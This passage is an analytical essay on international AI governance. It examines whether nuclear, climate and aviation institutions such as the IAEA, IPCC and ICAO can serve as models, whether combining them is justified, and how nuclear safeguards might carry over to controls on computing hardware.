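# Combining Nuclear, Climate and Aviation Precedents in the Governance of AI

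## What does it mean to say that no single precedent fits AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the laws, standards, agreements and institutions through which governments and firms try to steer how people build and use AI. Most of it is national or voluntary. Since 2023, politicians, company heads and researchers have also debated what international AI governance should look like, often by comparing AI with other fields. Nuclear technology, the climate and air travel all raised problems that no state could handle alone, and states built institutions in response. One of these institutions becomes a precedent when someone proposes it as a model for AI.

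The common view is that no single precedent fits AI because each matches it in some respects but not in others (partial fit). Many authors therefore propose a combined design, which might take inspection from the nuclear case, scientific assessment from the climate case and certification (a formal finding by an authority that a product, firm or state meets a standard) from aviation, and run them side by side. Whether that step is sound depends largely on what people mean by "does not fit", and they mean at least two different things.

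### The three institutions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs a safeguards system under which states declare the types, amounts and locations of their nuclear material. The agency checks these declarations through accounting, on-site inspections, seals and cameras. It cannot punish a state that breaks the rules, but its board reports the state to the UN Security Council, which may then impose sanctions, as Trevor Findlay explains in *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert chapters from Microsoft, which itself builds AI.

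The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess published climate research for the panel's 195 member governments. The panel does no research of its own, and the IPCC (2024) describes its reports as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive", meaning that it does not tell governments what to do.

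A 1944 convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO develops technical standards that its member states write into their own law, and it audits how well those states supervise aviation. It does not audit airlines or airports and cannot enforce its standards. It calls interpreting and implementing them "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities".

All three bodies leave the last step to others. The IAEA reports violations to the Security Council, the IPCC gives its findings to negotiators, and ICAO passes its standards to national regulators.

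- A regime is the set of rules, norms and procedures that states follow in one area of international relations. For example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the IAEA inspections that check it belong to the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons.
- A regime complex is a group of partially overlapping institutions that govern one issue, with no agreed ranking among them. Climate policy has one: a UN framework convention, the IPCC, the Green Climate Fund and the development banks all work on it, and none commands the others.
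- A function is one job that governance must do, such as assessing evidence, setting rules, checking compliance or enforcing. Setting rules is ICAO's main function.
- A supporting condition is something outside an institution that its success depended on. ICAO's standards carry weight partly because the United States, the largest market for air travel, restricts airlines from countries whose regulators fall short of them.
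- A link is a point where one institution must act on what another produces. The Security Council's decision on an IAEA report is a link, and so is a climate negotiator's use of an IPCC assessment.

### The "IAEA for AI"

The nuclear model came first. In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future AI far more capable than even human-level general AI. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models), would answer to an international authority. That authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed a system. They thought that tracking compute and energy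 use might make the scheme workable, and they pictured a gradual start, with companies adopting parts of it voluntarily and individual countries following.

They also limited the agency to existential risk, leaving individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need neither licences nor audits, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in where that threshold fell. Still, the proposal was fairly precise about the agency's functions. It would check and restrict, but do very little of the technical assistance and promotion of peaceful uses that the real IAEA also carries out.

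António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea three weeks later. At a press briefing on 12 June (officially transcribed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*), he said that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. The IAEA appealed to him because it had a solid base of knowledge and "some regulatory functions", even if limited ones. He also said that norms for a field moving this quickly would probably be outdated the day after states agreed them, so governance would have to rely heavily on codes of conduct and other non-binding soft law. That reliance fits poorly with the IAEA model, which is best known for binding inspections.

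In July, Guterres addressed the Security Council's first meeting on the threats that AI might pose to international peace. He welcomed calls for a new UN entity inspired by "such models as" the IAEA, ICAO or the IPCC, the United Nations reported. Within two months, the IAEA had gone from being the only model to one of three. The tasks Guterres described for the new entity were gathering expertise and supporting joint research and development. They did not include inspection, the function for which OpenAI's founders had invoked the IAEA.

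Others noticed that the models did different jobs. In *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, published in The Economist's preview of 2024, Ludwig Siegele named ICAO, the IAEA and the European particle-physics laboratory CERN as the preferred templates, and called them respectively a standards-setter, a nuclear cop and a research outfit. Microsoft argued in the foreword to its 2024 volume that it was more useful to ask which governance functions AI needed than which analogy was most apt.

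### The objections

An early complaint in the news site Quartz concerned the IAEA itself. Quartz pointed out that North Korea had joined in 1974 and left in 1994, and that the agency's director general had said in 2019 that budget cuts and the growing accessibility of nuclear technology made it hard to keep up with inspections. Findlay supports the point about money, noting that the agency's budget has not grown in real terms since 1985. But this objection concerns the quality of the model rather than its fit with AI, since it would apply to any new inspectorate with a tight budget.

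*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects objections from critics in academic and popular outlets that the nuclear precedent fits AI poorly. One objection is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Three others concern detection, the role of private firms, and the lack of an agreed view of the risk.

Nuclear weapons development is easier to detect than software. Findlay notes that before a nuclear weapon can kill anyone, someone has to mine the material, process it, enrich it, shape it into an explosive, mount it on a delivery vehicle and launch it. Most of those stages involve physical objects that an inspector can look for. Software gives inspectors far less to look for, because people can copy and move it without leaving much trace. Several authors in Hatz's review reply that advanced chips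 are physical and that an inspectorate could count them.

The second difference is who holds the technology. In the 1950s the nuclear industry barely existed and governments ran almost all of it, so it made sense for an agency to deal only with governments. Findlay still considers the IAEA's distance from industry a flaw, one it has only recently begun to address. In AI, a small number of companies hold the expertise. He suggests involving them from the start, and mentions the International Labour Organization, where employers and trade unions are represented alongside governments, as an alternative to the IAEA's structure.

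Several of the works that Hatz reviews contrast the present disagreement over AI's risks with the united response to the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. The contrast is real but easy to overstate. The IAEA began work twelve years after Hiroshima, and its safeguards did not become mandatory for states without nuclear weapons until the NPT entered into force in 1970. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, think the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If they are right, agreement that a technology is dangerous achieves little unless the major powers also want the same restraint.

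These objections weakened the case for a single agency fairly quickly. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for one institutional solution had faded by March 2024, and many expected several overlapping bodies to emerge instead.

### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Hatz, a researcher in peace and conflict studies at Uppsala University, thinks the critics are criticizing the wrong thing. Her chapter reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or institutions. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language texts, pairing terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA" with "artificial intelligence", and then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She excluded texts that did not engage with an actual nuclear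 case or theory, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

The works fall into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, where the works cover the years around the first atomic bomb, including the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The second is international security and strategy, which includes adaptations of deterrence theory and proposals to control chips as states control fissile material. The third is international institutions and agreements, including the idea of an "IAEA for AI". The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where the precedents are the regulators of nuclear power stations and, often, of civil aviation.

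Most of the works on international institutions that discuss the IAEA stress the model's limits, and several recommend combining functions from different precedents. By contrast, Hatz describes the work on domestic regulation as quite optimistic that AI rules can build on proven frameworks. The nuclear precedent therefore looks weak or promising depending on what an author wants to use it for, which is some evidence that "does the nuclear model fit?" is too broad a question.

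Her central finding is that the nuclear comparison can be useful even without close similarity. Nuclear strategy provides a vocabulary for describing competition between rivals, which can also help show where and why the AI case differs. Nuclear history also offers warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues, for instance, read the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan as a lesson about proposals that lock in one country's lead. And because governments once seriously discussed handing control of atomic energy to an international body, equally drastic ideas about AI become easier to discuss.

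Hatz argues well that a precedent can be a bad template and still a useful comparison, but this does not help much with designing institutions. She selected works that already found the nuclear case useful and reports what they use it for, which leaves open whether their advice would succeed. She also passes on a caution from Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan, that history offers a sample of one. A combined design does use its precedents as templates, one function at a time, so the question of fit arises again for each part.

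### Two meanings of partial fit

In the first meaning, a precedent suits one function of AI governance but not others. The IPCC is a model for assessing evidence, which is all its founders wanted it to do. It has no inspectors and sets no binding rules, and a similar panel for AI could not check whether a company had kept a promise about a dangerous model. Another institution could do the checking. This kind of partial fit is a reason to combine precedents, because one may have what another lacks.

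In the second meaning, a precedent suits the function, but AI lacks the conditions that made it work. IAEA safeguards are an obvious model for checking compliance, which is what OpenAI's founders wanted. But safeguards were voluntary at first, applied when a state supplying nuclear material to another wanted reassurance against its misuse. The NPT then made them binding on states without nuclear weapons, and Findlay credits the treaty with vastly increasing the agency's importance and technical capacity. AI has no counterpart to the NPT. An AI inspectorate that copied the IAEA's procedures could still visit only those who invited it. Adding a scientific panel and a standards body would not change that, since neither can oblige a state to admit inspectors.

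A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine that other institutions have taken over every remaining function, and ask whether the problem would persist. Those institutions would make up for the IPCC's lack of inspectors, but not for the missing treaty.

One precedent can be partial in both ways at once. An AI panel modeled on the IPCC would lack inspectors, but a second body could supply them. It might also lack the large published literature that climate scientists work from, which would be hard for another body to provide if companies kept their results to themselves.

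The objections to an IAEA for AI also fall under these two meanings. The objection that AI is too broad for one agency belongs mainly to the first, because several bodies can share the work if AI raises many different problems. The objections that software is hard to detect and that private firms dominate the field belong mostly to the second, because both would make any inspectorate's work harder, even one that formed part of a larger design.

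The lack of an agreed view of the risk is harder to classify. As a missing condition, it should count against combination, but an assessment body might help to produce the agreement. In their chapter of the Microsoft volume, Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona write that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, played a key role in the creation of the UN climate convention two years later. If one part of a design can create a condition that another part needs, there is a case for combining them even where the second kind of misfit applies. That case is harder to make, because the link between the two parts must work and the assessment must come early enough to benefit the inspectorate.

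## Does it follow that several precedents should be combined?

People who decide that no single precedent fits AI usually go on to propose combining several. They may be right, but the proposal does not follow from that finding alone. The finding is that existing institutions fit AI only partly, while a combined design would consist mostly of new institutions, so further claims are needed to support it.

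### The main designs

In the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* (2023), Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed 49 proposed international AI institutions and sorted them by function into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, conducting joint research, and distributing benefits. They counted 35 precedents that authors commonly invoke for these models and added 24 promising ones that authors rarely mention. Some authors proposed several bodies at once, so the 49 are not all rival plans. Maas and Villalobos found most of the proposals vague about what the new institution would need.

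*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes one of the fuller designs. Its eleven authors include university researchers and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, companies that the proposed bodies would affect. The paper starts from eight functions. Four concern research and access: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states to implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as compute. Ho and colleagues could name an existing international effort for only three of the eight. The OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the G7 and others were working on consensus, two international standards bodies were writing technical standards, and the United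 States, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The paper then groups the eight functions into four model institutions, each with its own precedents.

In August 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman published "The AI Power Paradox" in *Foreign Affairs*. As Maas and Villalobos summarise it, they called for a global scientific body to advise governments on questions as basic as what AI is, and a US–China arrangement with guardrails that a third party would propose and police. They also called for a Geotechnology Stability Board to coordinate national regulators, help stop companies from moving to wherever the rules were weakest, and perhaps block uploads of highly dangerous open-source models.

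Guterres appointed a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, whose 39 members published an interim report that December. In their Carnegie Endowment paper on regime complexes, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick note that the Body presumed there would be several institutions but did not settle how closely to link them. The Body also acknowledged that the UN could not be the sole arbiter of AI governance. It published its final report in 2024, and the General Assembly has since decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

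Klein and Patrick offered their own version in March 2024, which set out four functions and critically assessed the precedents for each. They complained that others had listed many analogies but had seldom examined their relevance in detail.

The World Internet Conference's more recent *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a UN platform, with a mandate from the General Assembly, that would borrow from four existing mechanisms. The World Internet Conference is an organisation based in China. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project, and most of the other contributors came from universities, companies and research institutes in China.

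| Design | Function | Precedent borrowed | Proposed body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Agreeing on opportunities and risks | IPCC; the panels on biodiversity and the ozone layer | Commission on Frontier AI |
| | Setting standards, helping states apply them, perhaps checking compliance | ICAO, IAEA, Financial Action Task Force | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| | Widening access to advanced AI | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), Global Fund, IAEA fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative |
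| | Safety research | CERN, the fusion project ITER | AI Safety Project |
| Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023 | Scientific advice | IPCC | Global scientific body |
| | Preventing US–China escalation | Confidence-building agreements between rivals* | Bilateral regime |
| | Keeping geopolitics stable | Financial Stability Board* | Geotechnology Stability Board |
| UN Advisory Body, 2023 | Scientific assessment | The ad hoc, IPCC-inspired report on the state of AI science | Standing scientific body |
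| | Watching for systemic risk | Financial Stability Board | A "techno-prudential model" |
| Klein and Patrick, Carnegie Endowment, 2024 | Scientific understanding | IPCC, ozone panels | One or more assessment panels |
| | Standards and harmonised rules | ICAO, the International Maritime Organization, Financial Action Task Force | Existing agencies, plus clubs of like-minded states |
| | Sharing access and benefits | Gavi, Global Fund, the NPT's bargain on peaceful use | Funding with moderate conditions |
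| | Collective security | IAEA, export-control groups, crisis-response bodies | Codes of conduct, confidence-building measures, early warning |
| World Internet Conference, 2025 | Assessment | IPCC | One UN platform for all four |
| | Standards | ICAO | |
| | Reviewing states' conduct | Peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety | |
| | Emergency response | International Health Regulations | |

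*The precedents with an asterisk are those with which Maas and Villalobos group the proposal.

The proposals in these rows combine precedents in different ways. Ho and colleagues take different functions from different precedents and give them to separate bodies, while the World Internet Conference puts everything it borrows on a single platform. Carlos Gutierrez's proposal, also in the review by Maas and Villalobos, likewise builds one organisation out of several precedents. It refers to the IPCC, Interpol's "red notice" alerts and the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system, and it would have a forum for member states, an expert board and a panel to which AI developers could appeal. Several precedents can therefore be combined in one institution, and governments could also create several institutions without drawing on any precedent.

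The nuclear entries also vary more than they first appear to. Ho and colleagues mention inspections of large data centres as a possible, more intrusive form of monitoring, partly analogous to IAEA safeguards. The World Internet Conference praises the IAEA's inspections, but its platform borrows peer review, in which states examine one another's nuclear safety. Two plans can therefore both draw on nuclear precedents and still differ on whether outsiders should carry out inspections.

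### Who recommends a combination, and who only expects one

Bremmer and Suleyman recommend their combination of precedents. The World Internet Conference recommends its own too, but in cautious terms, saying that states "could further explore" the platform and might gradually add binding obligations through conventions.

Ho and colleagues stop short of a recommendation. They do not claim that their grouping of functions is the most promising one, and they leave open whether existing organisations could take on the work. They think a Commission on Frontier AI would have a worthwhile aim in most circumstances but might fail to build a consensus. They expect a Governance Organization to be valuable if AI poses global risks that one country's technical defences cannot contain. They doubt that the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other development programmes do, and they are unsure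 that the Safety Project is the best way to do safety research. For the goal of safe development and use, they answer "yes" to the softer functions of setting standards and helping states implement them, but only "maybe" to the harder functions of monitoring compliance and controlling inputs.

Klein and Patrick mainly predict that a regime complex will emerge, because the problems are varied, the great powers are rivals, and no authority could orchestrate the whole. But they also endorse one, writing that AI's complexities necessitate several institutions and that a decentralised approach suits it. The endorsement needs separate support. By their own account, regime complexes grow out of the accumulated efforts of many actors with no central direction, so one could appear whether or not it was a good idea. Their prediction therefore gives governments much more reason to prepare for several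 overlapping institutions than to prefer them.

Maas and Villalobos suggest that knowing which functions are compatible could help designers borrow the best features of each model instead of copying one. They sketch four possible hybrids, including an integrated regulator that both sets rules and verifies compliance, and a control body that would combine non-proliferation and export controls with decisions about who gets access. They list combining models as a direction for further research, not as a recommendation or a prediction.

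### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the reasoning from partial fit to a combined design runs roughly as follows.

1. AI governance needs several functions.
2. No single precedent supplies them all.
3. For each function, some precedent fits.
4. Designers can separate each function from its original setting without breaking it.
5. The separated functions will work together.
6. Therefore, governments should combine several precedents.

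The first premise is hard to dispute, although researchers disagree on the number. Ho and colleagues list eight functions, Maas and Villalobos seven models, and Klein and Patrick four functions. They divide the same work differently. For example, Ho and colleagues treat setting standards and helping states implement them as two functions, while Klein and Patrick largely treat them as one.

People who say that no single precedent fits usually mean the second premise. It is true that no precedent covers the whole list for AI, but one existing institution already combines several functions. The IAEA appears in four of the seven models that Maas and Villalobos describe: as a coordinator of policy, as an enforcer, as the holder of a fuel bank that supplies uranium to countries that cannot get it elsewhere, and, through a 1986 convention, as a channel for early warning of nuclear accidents.

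Partial fit does not establish anything further. The IPCC has no inspectors, but it does not follow that some other institution has inspectors who would be useful for AI. Partial fit of the second kind, where AI lacks the conditions that made a precedent work, even counts against the next premise, because there may be no precedent that fits the function.

The third premise is demanding because it covers every function. Suppose, for illustration, that each function has a nine-in-ten chance of having a precedent that fits, and that these chances are independent. The chance that every function has one is about 66% with four functions and about 43% with eight. A designer could reasonably borrow only where a precedent fits, but then something else has to supply the rest of the design.

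Access to AI is a good test, because each of the obvious precedents covers only part of the problem. Gavi has helped low-income countries obtain vaccines since 2000. It negotiates prices with manufacturers or shares the cost with governments, and its advance funding commitments kept manufacturers producing a malaria vaccine. Klein and Patrick think a similar fund could help poorer countries obtain AI products or build their own, with each government choosing its priorities. But they expect donors to want safeguards, because AI could be destabilising in ways that vaccines are not.

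Article IV of the NPT gives countries that renounce nuclear weapons a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and suppliers transfer it on condition that the recipients accept IAEA safeguards. Klein and Patrick, like Boudreaux and colleagues, attribute this arrangement to the superpowers' shared interest in restraint, which left countries that disliked the conditions with no other supplier. Today a country that found Western conditions too strict might turn to China, which presents its development aid as unconditional.

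They expect AI to end up between the two models, with moderately conditional access. That may be the best available outcome, but it means combining Gavi's delivery method with the NPT's conditions, and the conditions lack support.

Joint research raises a different problem, which is deciding what makes a precedent fit. Philipp Slusallek, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, has called for a "CERN for AI" in which data and knowledge flow freely between collaborators. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe also takes CERN as a model, but it would keep information in silos and control access to models, because participants might otherwise copy a company's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system). Both proposals borrow CERN's pooled talent and equipment but differ on its openness. A body that had to guard commercial secrets from its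 own researchers might lose some of CERN's appeal to scientists.

For extreme risks, Klein and Patrick suggest learning from planetary defence, the effort to detect asteroids that might hit the Earth. Governing AI would also involve watching for an unlikely catastrophe, but AI systems are unlike asteroids. Astronomers believe that there are up to about 1,000 near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across, have found 95% of them, and know that none is on course to hit us. Nobody has a comparable estimate for dangerous AI systems, and companies can build new ones.

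The fourth premise concerns what happens to a function when it is moved out of its original setting, and the Financial Action Task Force shows why this matters. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it rates countries on whether their laws and practices meet its standards. Although it is an informal arrangement, a poor rating does harm because private banks tend to reduce their dealings with countries on its blacklist. Klein and Patrick suggest that a similar body could rate countries on their AI rules and so discourage companies from operating or investing where standards are low.

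Copying the rating procedure would be easy, but finding an equivalent of the banks would be hard. A bank that deals with a blacklisted country takes on a risk it would rather avoid, whereas an AI company might find a country with lax rules attractive, and Klein and Patrick worry about companies gravitating to such places. Without some penalty for the company, a low rating could even attract companies. Governments might supply the penalty, for instance by refusing imports from low-rated countries, but the design would then depend on those governments rather than on the rating.

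The fifth premise concerns the links between the parts. Ho and colleagues describe four institutions that could depend heavily on one another. They expect it to be hard to persuade states to adopt the Governance Organization's standards without a global consensus on the risks, which the Commission is meant to produce. They also suggest offering access to the Collaborative's AI as a reward for joining the Organization's regime. But the Collaborative may have to require its members to join that regime, to avoid spreading dangerous technology. In that case, the Organization and the Collaborative would each need the other to be running already.

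This is not fatal, since the NPT tied access to restraint in a similar way and states agreed to both at once. But the NPT was a single treaty, negotiated as a package. If separate groups of states set up the two AI bodies at different times, the first would have to operate without the other. A Collaborative that opened early might distribute AI systems before anyone had agreed on safeguards, and an Organization that opened early would have less to offer its members.

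Some functions also conflict. Klein and Patrick point out that spreading access to AI widely is in tension with keeping it from people who would misuse it. A single institution can hold both goals and debate the balance internally, whereas two institutions with separate members and budgets can each meet their own goal while undermining the other's. The number of possible links also grows faster than the number of institutions. Four institutions form six possible pairs, and eight form twenty-eight. Most of these pairs would not need to cooperate closely, but a designer has to know which ones do.

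### Other responses to the same finding

Even if all five premises were true, they would show only that a combined design could work, not that governments should choose it over the alternatives. Maas and Villalobos describe five broad approaches to international AI governance, one of which is to build new institutions on the model of old ones. The others are to rely on national rules with effects abroad, apply existing international law as it stands, adapt existing institutions, and invent entirely new kinds of institution. Someone who accepts that no single precedent fits can still choose among most of these.

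The response closest to the original proposals is to adapt the nearest single model. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar, has proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency along the lines of the IAEA. It would write safety standards, develop forensic methods to identify who was behind a "rogue" AI, collect and share information, and give early notice of emergencies. He would also copy the IAEA's Board of Governors, which supervises the agency more continuously than its annual conference of members does. Others would borrow a different part of the IAEA. According to Maas and Villalobos, a critic named Stewart thinks IAEA-style safeguards do not suit AI systems and finds better lessons in the agency's advisory missions, which assess how well prepared a country's regulators are.

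An adapted single model has one clear advantage over a combined design. Its parts answer to the same board, so the fifth premise becomes a matter of management rather than diplomacy between organisations. Designers can also add a function the original lacks, so the first kind of partial fit is no great obstacle. The second kind remains, because a wider mandate would not create the missing treaty or the specific incentives to take part that, as Maas and Villalobos note, an IAEA-style agency also needs.

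Governments could instead extend the bodies and treaties they already have. They could give an international agency an AI unit, as Rumtin Sepasspour proposes for the International Electrotechnical Commission, or give the G20 a coordinating committee on AI. They could also use explanatory memoranda and similar legal tools to make clear that an existing treaty covers AI. Klein and Patrick favour this approach for most uses of AI in particular sectors. They want existing institutions to become "AI literate" as soon as possible, and note that the IAEA and the World Health Organization had already started work on AI in their own fields.

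Extension largely avoids the fourth premise, because the function stays where it is. If ICAO set standards for AI in civil aviation, the usual incentives to follow ICAO's standards would still apply. Extension also matches a trend that Maas and Villalobos observe, in which states now tend to extend existing norms and institutions more readily than they create new ones. Its weakness is that it covers general-purpose models poorly, because they do not belong to any one sector and an aviation agency has no reason to ask how a company trained them.

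Some extensions have also disappointed. France and Canada first imagined the Global Partnership on AI as a panel like the IPCC, but Klein and Patrick judged in 2024 that it lacked an authoritative role and was unlikely to gain one soon, partly because its members must endorse the OECD's AI principles. They concluded that no existing institution could take on scientific assessment, and that this function, at least, needed something new.

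Another response is to start from AI's own features. Advanced systems take a great deal of compute to develop, are built mostly by a few private companies, and change quickly. A designer starting from these facts might propose a register of advanced chips, checks built into the chips themselves, or automated monitoring of large training runs, which Ho and colleagues think might allow closer inspection without exposing secrets. Maas and Villalobos also mention "regulatory markets" as an example of a new mechanism. This approach borrows from no precedent, so it does not need the third or fourth premise, but it needs the fifth if it creates more than one body.

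An institution designed without precedents has no track record by which to judge whether it works. Even a poor precedent shows how states behaved when the rules became inconvenient. Designers may also return to the precedents when they work out the details. Oliver Guest, for example, has proposed an International Agency for Artificial Intelligence that would verify compliance through both mechanisms built into chips and on-site inspections like those of the IAEA.

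A more modest response is to use precedents only as warnings. Hatz's review includes some, such as the lessons that other writers draw from the failed Baruch Plan. Klein and Patrick treat cyberspace governance as a warning about what happens when major powers disagree. Ho and colleagues point out that negotiations over verification often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention. Maas and Villalobos cite critics of an IAEA for AI, who note that the agency adopted its first safeguards document four years after its founding and gained its strongest verification powers only in 1997, after forty years.

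Warnings are easier to justify because they don't depend on any of the last three premises. But a government can't use them to decide what to build, and they still assume some similarity between the cases. The IAEA's slow growth is a bad sign for AI only if whatever slowed it would slow an AI agency too.

Governments can combine these responses. Klein and Patrick, for example, would extend existing agencies to cover AI in particular sectors and create a new body for scientific assessment.

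### The best case for combining, and its costs

Klein and Patrick argue that a regime complex suits AI partly because it allows a division of labour. Governments need to understand the technology, widen access to it and regulate its military use at the same time, and one institution would struggle to do all three. Membership can also vary with the task. The whole UN can discuss principles, a small group of states with advanced AI can move faster on urgent risks, and companies can hold seats where their knowledge matters.

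The third reason is probably the strongest. Treaties take years to negotiate and ratify, and Klein and Patrick think they will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Several looser bodies can start with voluntary commitments and strengthen them later. The Financial Action Task Force began as a G7 project, and the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. Voluntary arrangements can also include some checking. In the UN Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review, for example, states assess one another's records.

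These are good reasons to have several institutions, but weaker reasons to model each one on a precedent. That step still depends on the third and fourth premises. The reasons also apply more strongly to some institutions than to others. Klein and Patrick expect a scientific body to come first, because its work is relatively technical, common standards to take longer, and broad agreement on collective security to be the hardest to reach. Ho and colleagues were similarly hesitant about monitoring and controls on inputs. If governments build a combined design as agreement allows, it may therefore lack an inspectorate for a long time, though that is the part some of its designers wanted most.

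Klein and Patrick also note that, with no institution in charge, the parts can contradict or duplicate one another, leave gaps, and make it harder to hold governments to account. They propose that countries negotiate shared principles at the outset. Yet they observe that the declarations of the G7, the OECD, China and others already use much the same words, such as "safe", "fair" and "transparent", while national rules diverge. Agreement on general principles has evidently not been enough to align those rules.

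The other drawback is rivalry. Governments that dislike one institution can go forum shopping, taking an issue to whichever body is likeliest to give them the result they want, or they can set up a competitor. Klein and Patrick say this is particularly common between adversaries such as the United States and China. They recommend wide participation on some issues, and they approve of Britain's decision to invite China to its 2023 AI Safety Summit. But they also see a use for clubs of like-minded states with higher standards, and they accept that groups such as the BRICS countries could respond with clubs of their own. One of their reasons for wanting several institutions is the freedom to choose members, but that freedom would also let rival blocs form.

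## What does nuclear-style control need, and can compute supply it?

People who propose inspectors for AI usually have the nuclear precedent in mind, but IAEA inspectors carry out only the middle steps of nuclear control. States must first declare what they hold, and other countries decide what to sell them. If inspectors find anything suspicious, diplomats decide how to respond. Proposals to govern compute copy all of these steps, with advanced chips in place of uranium and plutonium.

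### From a declaration to the Security Council

A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares its nuclear material and describes each facility, including its layout and the quantity and flow of material inside. It has to send preliminary information about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.

Inspectors cannot watch everything, so they work to targets for how much missing material they should detect and how soon. The amount is the "significant quantity", which the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The agency bases the time on its estimate of how long a state would need to convert the material into metal parts for a weapon. The detection goals in the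 table come from the glossary's 2001 edition, in which the IAEA allowed more time for detection in states that it had found to have no undeclared nuclear activities.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
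| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

A state with plutonium metal could therefore finish the parts weeks before the agency expected to notice. The conversion estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the state has already built the workshops, rehearsed the process and assembled the rest of the bomb. Still, safeguards deter mainly by making discovery likely, and they can't guarantee a timely warning.

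The quantities are open to dispute too. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, it would need about twice as many inspections on an already tight budget. What counts as a significant amount therefore depends partly on how much inspection member states will fund.

Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find. In most reactors and fuel stores the material comes in separate items, so inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, read their identification marks and check the seals. In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, they have to measure the material, and some of it stays behind in pipes and filters. The IAEA reports that it spent 14,302 days on verification in the field in 2023 and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras.

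If the records and the findings disagree, the inspectors look for an innocent explanation. A discrepancy of one significant quantity or more counts as a possible anomaly, as does denying inspectors access or tampering with their equipment. The agency refers matters it cannot resolve to its board, and from there they go to the Security Council.

Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions. The same five states are the nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. The treaty does not oblige them to accept safeguards, though each accepts some voluntarily under an agreement with the IAEA. Two of the five are the United States and China, where companies develop most of the leading AI systems. Copying this arrangement directly would give a veto over sanctions to the states that an AI inspectorate most needed to inspect.

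### What the system depends on

The IAEA's success comes partly from the materials it monitors. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, so instruments can identify and measure them, and inspectors can wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared nuclear work. A bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which come from enrichment and reprocessing plants that few countries have.

The NPT offered states peaceful nuclear technology in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Security guarantees helped too, because allies such as Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection and had less need for their own bomb. The countries that sold nuclear equipment also had to refuse the same customers, because otherwise a buyer turned away by one could go to another.

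Governments built nuclear controls in stages. India, which had never joined the NPT, tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common conditions for nuclear sales. The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members, so Cold War rivals were jointly restricting sales to third countries.

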